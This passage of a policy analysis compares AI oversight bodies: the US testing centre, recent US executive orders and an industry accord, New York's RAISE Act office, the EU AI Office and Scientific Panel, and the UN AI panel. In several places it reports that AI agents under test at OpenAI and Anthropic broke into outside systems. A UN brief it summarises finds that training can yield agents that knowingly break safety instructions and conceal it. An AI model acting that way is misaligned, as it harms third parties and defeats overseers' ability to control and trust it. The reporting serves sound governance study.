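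Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, but Kelly left within weeks. In June Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI, also dropping "safety" from the name, as Britain had done with its own institute four months earlier. He changed its mandate by announcement. It was to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign AI systems and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

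The centre got its third name in the autumn of 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence". By then the centre was struggling. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story from 8 November, reports that a new director appointed in April lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million.

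The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI finds the tests useful, but companies have little to fear from the centre because it can't give them orders and no longer publishes its research.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news website The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official said the move was needed because of coordination problems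 with the Commerce Department.

A month later, two former officials told the AP that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect, because no public document lists who may change or delay a report.

The argument in favour is that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This has some force, because CAISI is a small unit within an agency of a larger department, and the people who make AI policy work elsewhere. It has $10 million and no permanent head, so it has little influence to lose. Britain's institute has benefited from having one of its leaders advise the prime minister.

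But prominence inside government is a poor substitute for publication. Fiscal councils are supposed to influence governments by informing voters, and a centre that reports only to the White House can't inform voters. If the president's aides ignored its warnings, nobody outside would know. The case for the move would be stronger if the centre had started publishing again, but by November it had not.

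### Executive Order 14409

Trump had already given the security agencies the leading role in pre-release testing. On 2 June 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which concerns the danger that advanced AI will help people break into computer systems. The order gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and to determine how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".

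The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks, decides which models are covered. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The commerce secretary only advises on the design of the scheme, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention the testing centre, although Reuters reports that the centre plays a part in the administration's testing framework.

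Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose the partners together. These partners might be power companies or banks, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

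The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the period in an earlier draft was 90 days.

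The definition of a covered model depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. This is narrower than the remit Lutnick gave CAISI a year earlier.

There is good reason for secrecy, since published tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is too high. The NSA, which decides which models need scrutiny, has its own interest in them because it breaks into foreign networks and could use a model that is good at hacking. It is also a likely customer, since three days after the order Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

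The order required federal agencies to build the tests and design the framework, but provided no new money. Developers do not have to take part, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to participate, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

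Developers may still feel some pressure to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The possibility of such a suspension gives companies a reason to show the government their next models early. But this pressure is unpredictable, because the order doesn't specify what test result would lead the government to intervene.

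### The September order and the accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed two documents about AI, an executive order and an accord with six companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies must use the new term, "Super Intelligence", in official documents and communications. The order has no bearing on whether a model is safe to release.

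The accord, titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is the document that concerns safety. It followed a summer in which AI agents hacked outside computer systems. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft are not among them.

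Each company commits to setting up strong internal controls and giving the staff responsible for them enough authority. The controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking. An independent external auditor is to assess whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board of directors then evaluates the internal and external auditors' reports.

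None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

Existing law might give the accord a little force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised an outside audit it had never commissioned. The FTC seems unlikely to take the lead, though. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

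Commentators on the accord disagree mainly about whether voluntary promises can work. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves questions unanswered. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it will need the backing of binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who heads a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

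The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The accord's main contribution is that six of them have now made the same promises in public. This could ease the race between developers, because each has less reason to skimp on safety if it knows its rivals are not skimping. For that to work, each company would need evidence about the others, but the signatories' announced steps do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

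### The Super Intelligence Force

At the September meeting, Trump also said he would name about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Within days he announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* describes its task as coordinating among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups.

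*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began with a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents. The Force can get the companies' attention, but its leading members are senior figures in an administration that has promised not to restrict AI. It is therefore a way for the president to supervise the industry, not an independent check on the president or the industry.

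In early December, the Force and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord's promises, which previously had none. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the commitments.

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
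| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards, so an auditor could start work with nothing definite to audit against. The standards are also internal, so a company with weak standards could get a good report. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor in December and meet the hiring deadline even if the auditor never finished. It is also unclear whether an auditor can be independent when the company chooses and pays it.

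### A commission that Congress may be unable to protect

The AI Regulatory Commission that Sunstein proposed in September 2026 would replace such promises with law. It would have the power to make rules, investigate and impose penalties. Sunstein prefers five members, including a chair, to a single head because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view. He contrasts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a multi-member body that Congress set up as an independent agency, with the Environmental Protection Agency, which has one head and belongs to the executive branch.

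The commission might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and unclassified versions. It would generally weigh the costs and benefits of its rules, and companies could challenge its rules and penalties in court. It would consult the secretaries of defence and state on some matters. Sunstein is undecided about whether the law should make AI companies fund the commission. He presents all of this as preliminary, but even a rough version would give the commission a statute and a duty to report, both of which CAISI lacks.

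The obstacle is the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to the president. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court nevertheless allowed Congress to protect FTC members from dismissal unless they were inefficient, neglected their duties or committed misconduct. The Court reasoned that their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later created many other commissions whose members had similar protection.

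In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without citing any of the legally permitted reasons. The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could now probably dismiss the members of a commission like Sunstein's just before they voted to delay a favoured company's model.

The best argument for the ruling is that voters can hold a president responsible for what an agency does only if the president controls it. Critics of fiscal councils make much the same point about unelected experts. But Congress is elected too, and it had decided that some regulators should be able to make unpopular decisions without fearing for their jobs. The case for such protection seems strong in AI, where a few very large companies have close relations with the White House.

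The separate ruling that preserved the Federal Reserve's independence is unlikely to help an AI commission that wrote rules and punished companies, because such a commission would be much more like the FTC than a central bank.

### What independence remains possible

The ruling concerns dismissal, so Congress can still protect an agency in other ways, such as by funding it outside the annual votes in Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But such funding does little to protect an agency whose head doesn't want to spend it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

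Congress could also give an AI agency a right to information and a duty to publish. For example, a law could require the agency to test every model above some threshold and publish a summary within 60 days. If the president replaced the agency's head, the new head would have the same duty, and a missing report would be obvious. A head who wanted to please the president could still publish a bland summary, but such a law would have made it much harder for CAISI to stop publishing without explanation.

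An independent adviser would probably be safest within Congress. The Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Budget Office both work for Congress, and the president can't dismiss the head of either. The head of the Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), however, the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. An AI office in Congress could therefore test models, audit agencies and publish its findings, but it could not fine a developer or block a release.

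Such an office could only advise, like a fiscal council. It would need access to models, and Congress could require developers to grant that access, but an executive agency or a court would have to enforce the requirement.

Another possibility is the design that the Council on Foreign Relations article expected, a private regulator modelled on FINRA. The president would not choose its board. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, and an AI version would probably need a federal supervisor too. The president could then influence the regulator through that supervisor.

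The best arrangement would probably combine a congressional office that tests models and publishes the results with an executive agency that acts on them. The president would control enforcement, as the Supreme Court requires, but could not hide evidence that enforcement was needed.

### New York's office

States do not face this problem, because the Supreme Court's ruling concerns the president and not state officials. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that made it similar to a Californian law.

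The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office oversees developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. These developers must register with the office by filing a statement about themselves, publish a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the office within 72 hours.

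The office can write further rules and must publish an annual report. If a developer fails to report or makes false statements, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The bad publicity would probably worry developers more than the fines, which are small relative to their revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest ones.

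New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The final act lets developers decide whether to release such a model. It also does not require an outside audit, unlike a newer Illinois law. The office will therefore learn about models mainly from the developers' own documents.

CAISSI, the federal centre, can examine models but has no power over the companies that build them, while New York's office has power over the companies but no right to examine their models. If the two worked together, CAISSI's test results could show whether a developer had been honest in its published framework, and New York could act on a false statement. But CAISSI has stopped publishing, so New York can't rely on it.

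The 72-hour reporting limit also does little about incidents that a developer fails to recognise, though it punishes companies that hide them. OpenAI's engineers, for example, took about two months this year to understand what their agents' network traffic meant.

The New York office's funding is more secure than CAISSI's. The developers it oversees pay its costs, so it does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for tax revenue. Payment is compulsory, unlike the levy that Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed for their voluntary body. But the legislature still has to authorise the spending, so it could restrict the office's budget.

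The office is not very independent of the governor, who appoints the head of its department with the state senate's consent. Its main advantage over CAISI is that its tasks are set by statute. A governor who wanted to narrow them would need the legislature to change the law, whereas Lutnick rewrote CAISI's remit with an announcement.

The greater danger to New York's office comes from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Duball notes that Congress has also tried to override state rules on AI, so far without success. The president can't dismiss New York's regulator, but Congress could pass a law that takes away the office's powers without creating a federal regulator to replace it.

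## The EU AI Office and its Scientific Panel

The European Union's AI Office can demand documents from developers, examine their models without their consent and fine them, which the British and American testing bodies cannot do. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. A Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum give the office outside advice.

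### Who supervises what

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, like the one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks. A system is a finished application, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and may run on a general-purpose model. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems.

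In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also put the AI Office in sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for certain sensitive areas, including AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts.

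If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool that ran on one of its own models, for example, the AI Office would supervise both the tool and the model. If a Spanish start-up built a similar tool on the same model, a Spanish authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

The AI Office unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, about a third of the number of technical experts at Britain's AISI (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The July amendments entitle the AI Office to adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process, so the guarantee is weak.

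### The two advisory bodies

The Commission appointed the members of both advisory bodies to two-year terms on 1 June 2026, two months before it gained its powers over general-purpose models. The Advisory Forum advises on the Act in general, including technical standards and practical problems in applying it. The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. They come from universities, civil society and industry, and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have a permanent role. Because companies sit on it, the forum is better suited to collecting the views of interested parties than to checking on developers.

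The Scientific Panel has 60 experts and focuses on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing among their backgrounds. Recruitment was slow. Applications closed in September 2025, more than eight months before the Commission announced the members, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

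The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's detailed rules. If suitable candidates apply, the Commission must appoint between one and three experts from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Nationals of these countries must make up at least four fifths of the panel. Researchers of other nationalities, including British, American, Canadian and Chinese, can therefore hold at most 12 of the 60 places, although the companies that build most of the leading models are in the United States and China.

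During their term, experts may not work for an AI provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model or system) or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publicly declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The regulation sets no waiting period before or after the term, so a researcher could join the panel a month after leaving a provider, or go straight from the panel to a job with a company whose model the panel had discussed.

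### What the panel advises on

The panel gives opinions on systemic risks, which are dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, and on which models pose them. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks. The panel also advises on methods for testing models and helps national authorities. An authority that wants help must apply to the AI Office, which decides whether the request is necessary and whether the experts have time.

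For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. The Commission's staff must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". Reports often leave out trade secrets, but "strategic interests" is a broad term that could cover almost any finding that is awkward for the Commission.

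### One alert, step by step

The panel's most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. For example, if several members suspect that a newly released model gives far more help with making a dangerous virus than its developer has reported, they can start work on an alert without the Commission's permission. *Article 90* of the Act allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

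Panel members may first want to see the developer's own test results. The panel can't demand them, so it has to ask the Commission to do so. Only a rapporteur with the support of a third of the members (20 of the 60) can make the request. The Commission could stop the request by not appointing a rapporteur. If it appoints one, the rapporteur must show that the panel can't do its task without the documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, and can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

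The panel then votes, and an alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 votes. The specialists in biological risk would have to persuade many engineers and auditors, although the panel's rules can allow votes in which silence counts as agreement. The specialists would also be unpaid for this work, because the Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The AI Office has two weeks to deal with the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks don't begin until the panel has supplied it. The AI Office can then close the alert without acting. It can also request information from the developer, evaluate the model or require changes, after informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit. If it acts, its staff appoint three panel members to advise on the measures.

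Article 90 of the Act says only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces a passage from the preamble that describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but in EU law the preamble is only a guide to interpreting the binding articles.

The panel's regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert, or to tell the Board or the public that it has done so, although the Office must give reasons when it rejects a request for documents as unnecessary. If 31 experts warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the AI Office disagreed, outsiders might never learn of the warning. The experts could not easily publicise it themselves, because the Commission can dismiss members who reveal confidential information.

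### Conformity assessment

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. The Act requires a check before release, called a conformity assessment, only for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is intended for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as recruitment, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The assessment covers areas such as risk management, data quality and security against attack.

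In most cases, the provider assesses itself. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only listed use in which a notified body currently has a role. A notified body is an outside organisation that national authorities have approved to check products against EU law.

| High-risk system | Who does the assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
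| Other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

For the last group, the law on a product sometimes lets manufacturers check their own work, without a notified body, if they follow official standards. They can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they also follow standards covering all the Act's requirements for such systems.

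The July amendments delayed the rules for listed uses by 16 months from their original start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities and assessment bodies. These are real obstacles, since a provider can't easily check its system against an unfinished standard.

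The delay will have effects well beyond 2027, because the rules don't apply to systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without assessing it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A provider that needs a notified body normally chooses and pays it, which creates the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings. The July amendments partly avoid this for systems the AI Office supervises by making the Commission responsible for the assessment, which it delegates to a notified body, although the provider still pays. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a similar separation between paying an assessor and choosing it. The change will affect few companies because it covers only systems that both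 need an outside assessment and fall under the AI Office. These will mostly be biometric systems built by companies with their own general-purpose models.

### Powers over developers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and request access to them. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

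The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. In New York, the maximum penalty for a developer's first violation is $1 million.

The July amendments describe the AI Office's powers over systems in more detail. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. The AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until the company obeys certain orders. It can also end a case by accepting a company's promises and making them binding, and must publish that decision.

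Inspectors can enter only premises inside the EU, and the leading American and Chinese developers do much of their work elsewhere. The AI Office therefore depends largely on documents and access to the models for evidence about that work, but a company that withholds either risks a fine.

### The planned investigations and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face a formal investigation, because their AI agents hacked outside organisations during tests in the summer of 2026. Both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office then sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said such requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.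 The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google had disclosed a similar incident in September, but the reported plan does not cover Google.

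The main legal question is whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during a test. Lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. One part of the exemption, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. This part would be hard to apply to a model that the company also sells. Another part, Article 2(8), is more useful to the companies because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the companies could reply that they never meant their agents to leave the test environment.

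People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the companies' offence would be their failure to foresee and reduce the danger, not the tests themselves.

Much may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market. If it was, Article 2(8) offers little protection, because it covers only work done before a model enters the market. Stan reports that one of the models in OpenAI's incident was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. The Commission's case is much weaker for a model that no customer has ever used. Timing could also complicate the case, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

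If the courts read the exemption broadly, the AI Office could do little about an unreleased model, even one that had already attacked other companies. Parliament and the member states would then have to change the law to close the gap. A narrow reading would let regulators influence how developers contain their experiments. This need not burden university laboratories, since the exemption for purely scientific models would still protect them.

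### An enforcer inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it lacks the independence of a good fiscal council. National governments nominate the commissioners, who also negotiate trade with the United States and promote European technology companies. The commissioners could drop a case against OpenAI to ease a trade dispute, or pursue one too eagerly to help a European competitor.

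The Scientific Panel depends on the Commission too. The Commission appoints the experts, names the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation, and provides the staff. It also decides whether to reappoint experts after two years, so a member who wants another term has a reason not to embarrass the Commission. Hungary's first fiscal council avoided this problem because its members were appointed for a single nine-year term.

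Defenders of the arrangement can point out that the Commission is bound by statute. The British and American governments changed the remits of their testing bodies by announcement, but the Commission can't remove a duty from the AI Act without the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The law also allows the Commission to dismiss the panel's experts only on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a breach of confidentiality, and not for issuing an unwelcome alert.

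The EU's Court of Justice is a further constraint, because it can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines under the Act. The Commission has enforced competition law under similar supervision for decades, and has imposed very large fines on American technology companies. This is good evidence that a political body can act against powerful firms, but it does not show how many cases the Commission has avoided for political reasons.

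These constraints protect companies from unfair punishment better than they protect the public from inaction. A company that is fined can challenge the fine in court. Someone who thinks the AI Office should have investigated a model will find it much harder to bring a case, because EU law gives the Commission wide discretion over which investigations to open. The panel is the main safeguard against inaction, but it can only issue an alert, which the AI Office can close.

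Under the July amendments, if a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system, the office must respond within four months and explain any refusal. This duty doesn't cover the panel's alerts. Parliament and the member states could extend it to them and require the office to publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details. The office would still make the decision, but it could no longer privately reject a warning supported by most of the panel.

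## The UN scientific panel and national advisory councils

The EU's Scientific Panel can send alerts to an office with power over developers, but the UN's AI panel and the advisory councils of Ireland and France can only give advice. They have no right to examine unreleased models, and nobody has to respond to what they publish.

### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their countries or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.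 The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The UN chose the members through an open call. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint, and this time the United States demanded a vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the list passed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

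The panel must summarize existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in an annual report, and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It must not cover military AI. Its work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can tell governments that developers design most of their own safety tests, but it shouldn't tell them to require outside tests by law. This distinction is hard to maintain. The United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies of this kind avoid prescribing policy yet make their findings directly applicable to decisions. In its first report, the panel comes close to a recommendation by calling a permanent UN forum for talks with developers a promising option.

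Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. They also promise not to take instructions from any government or other outside source. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it sets no rule on when a member with a conflict must withdraw from a discussion.

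### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after three months that included a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Governments face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, because acting now means relying on thin evidence, but by the time better evidence arrives it may be too late. The panel also found that government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share.

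The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting. Delegates had five days to read it before the meeting opened in Geneva on 6 July.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's findings. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. The panel concluded that all three were present. It considered neglect of basic cybersecurity the obvious lesson, but was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly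 break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

This brief appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, and the UN had no power to review or approve it. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Two designs that give governments a say

Many people compare the AI panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments a much larger role. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help define the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. Governments go through each summary line by line. A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years.

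*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written by a group at Oxford while states were still negotiating, suggested a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would sit alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The experts would write the annual report. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote.

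If all 40 states voted, 27 could rewrite a passage against the experts' wishes and 14 could block the whole report. No single government could do either, whereas one determined objector on the climate panel can delay a sentence.

| | Climate panel | Oxford proposal | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the reports | Experts | 15 to 20 experts, drawing on four working groups | 40 experts |
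| Governments' power over the text | Approve the summary line by line | Add footnotes; amend or approve by two thirds | None |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | One year | One year |

Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that it wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The final resolution gives states no control over the reports. Governments could not agree on rules of procedure, so the resolution has none, and the panel had to invent its own working methods while it wrote its first report.

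The Oxford proposal was stricter about industry. It would have barred anyone currently working for a company or a government from the expert committee, and let companies contribute through a separate advisory council. According to Oweke, four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

### Acceptance or speed

Government approval is slow, but it makes a report harder for governments to disown. A minister whose officials agreed to a sentence about rising seas can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of a few scientists. Morse and colleagues expect states to publicise reports they have approved and to use them more.

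The delay is a much bigger problem in AI than in climate science. The panel's *Preliminary Report* cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Suppose the best model can handle one-hour tasks on the day a panel stops collecting evidence. If the trend continues, the best model will handle tasks of 1.3 to 1.7 hours after three months and 3.3 to 8 hours after a year. After three years, the time Oweke says the UN's biodiversity panel takes to produce an assessment, it will handle tasks of at least 35 hours. The trend can't be relied on to last that long, but even if progress were much slower, governments would be debating the wording of a report on models that hardly anyone still used.

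Some of the panel's subjects change more slowly. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and AI systems work badly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. Neither fact is likely to change much in a year, so governments could take longer to approve a chapter on them. The Oxford proposal allowed a similar arrangement, in which working groups could publish drafts on urgent subjects without waiting for the council of states.

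American opposition strengthens the case for leaving governments out. Under the climate panel's rules, the United States could have contested every line of the September brief. It might then have felt bound by the text that survived, but this seems unlikely because it objected to the UN dealing with the subject at all. The panel probably gained speed and frankness without losing much American support. It may have lost more support among developing countries, which had asked for a role and didn't get one.

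States that dislike the panel's reports cannot edit them, but they could still vote to end the panel. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

### Doubts about the panel's independence

A panel that governments do not check has to earn trust in some other way. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not yet done so. They object that information is missing, and stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

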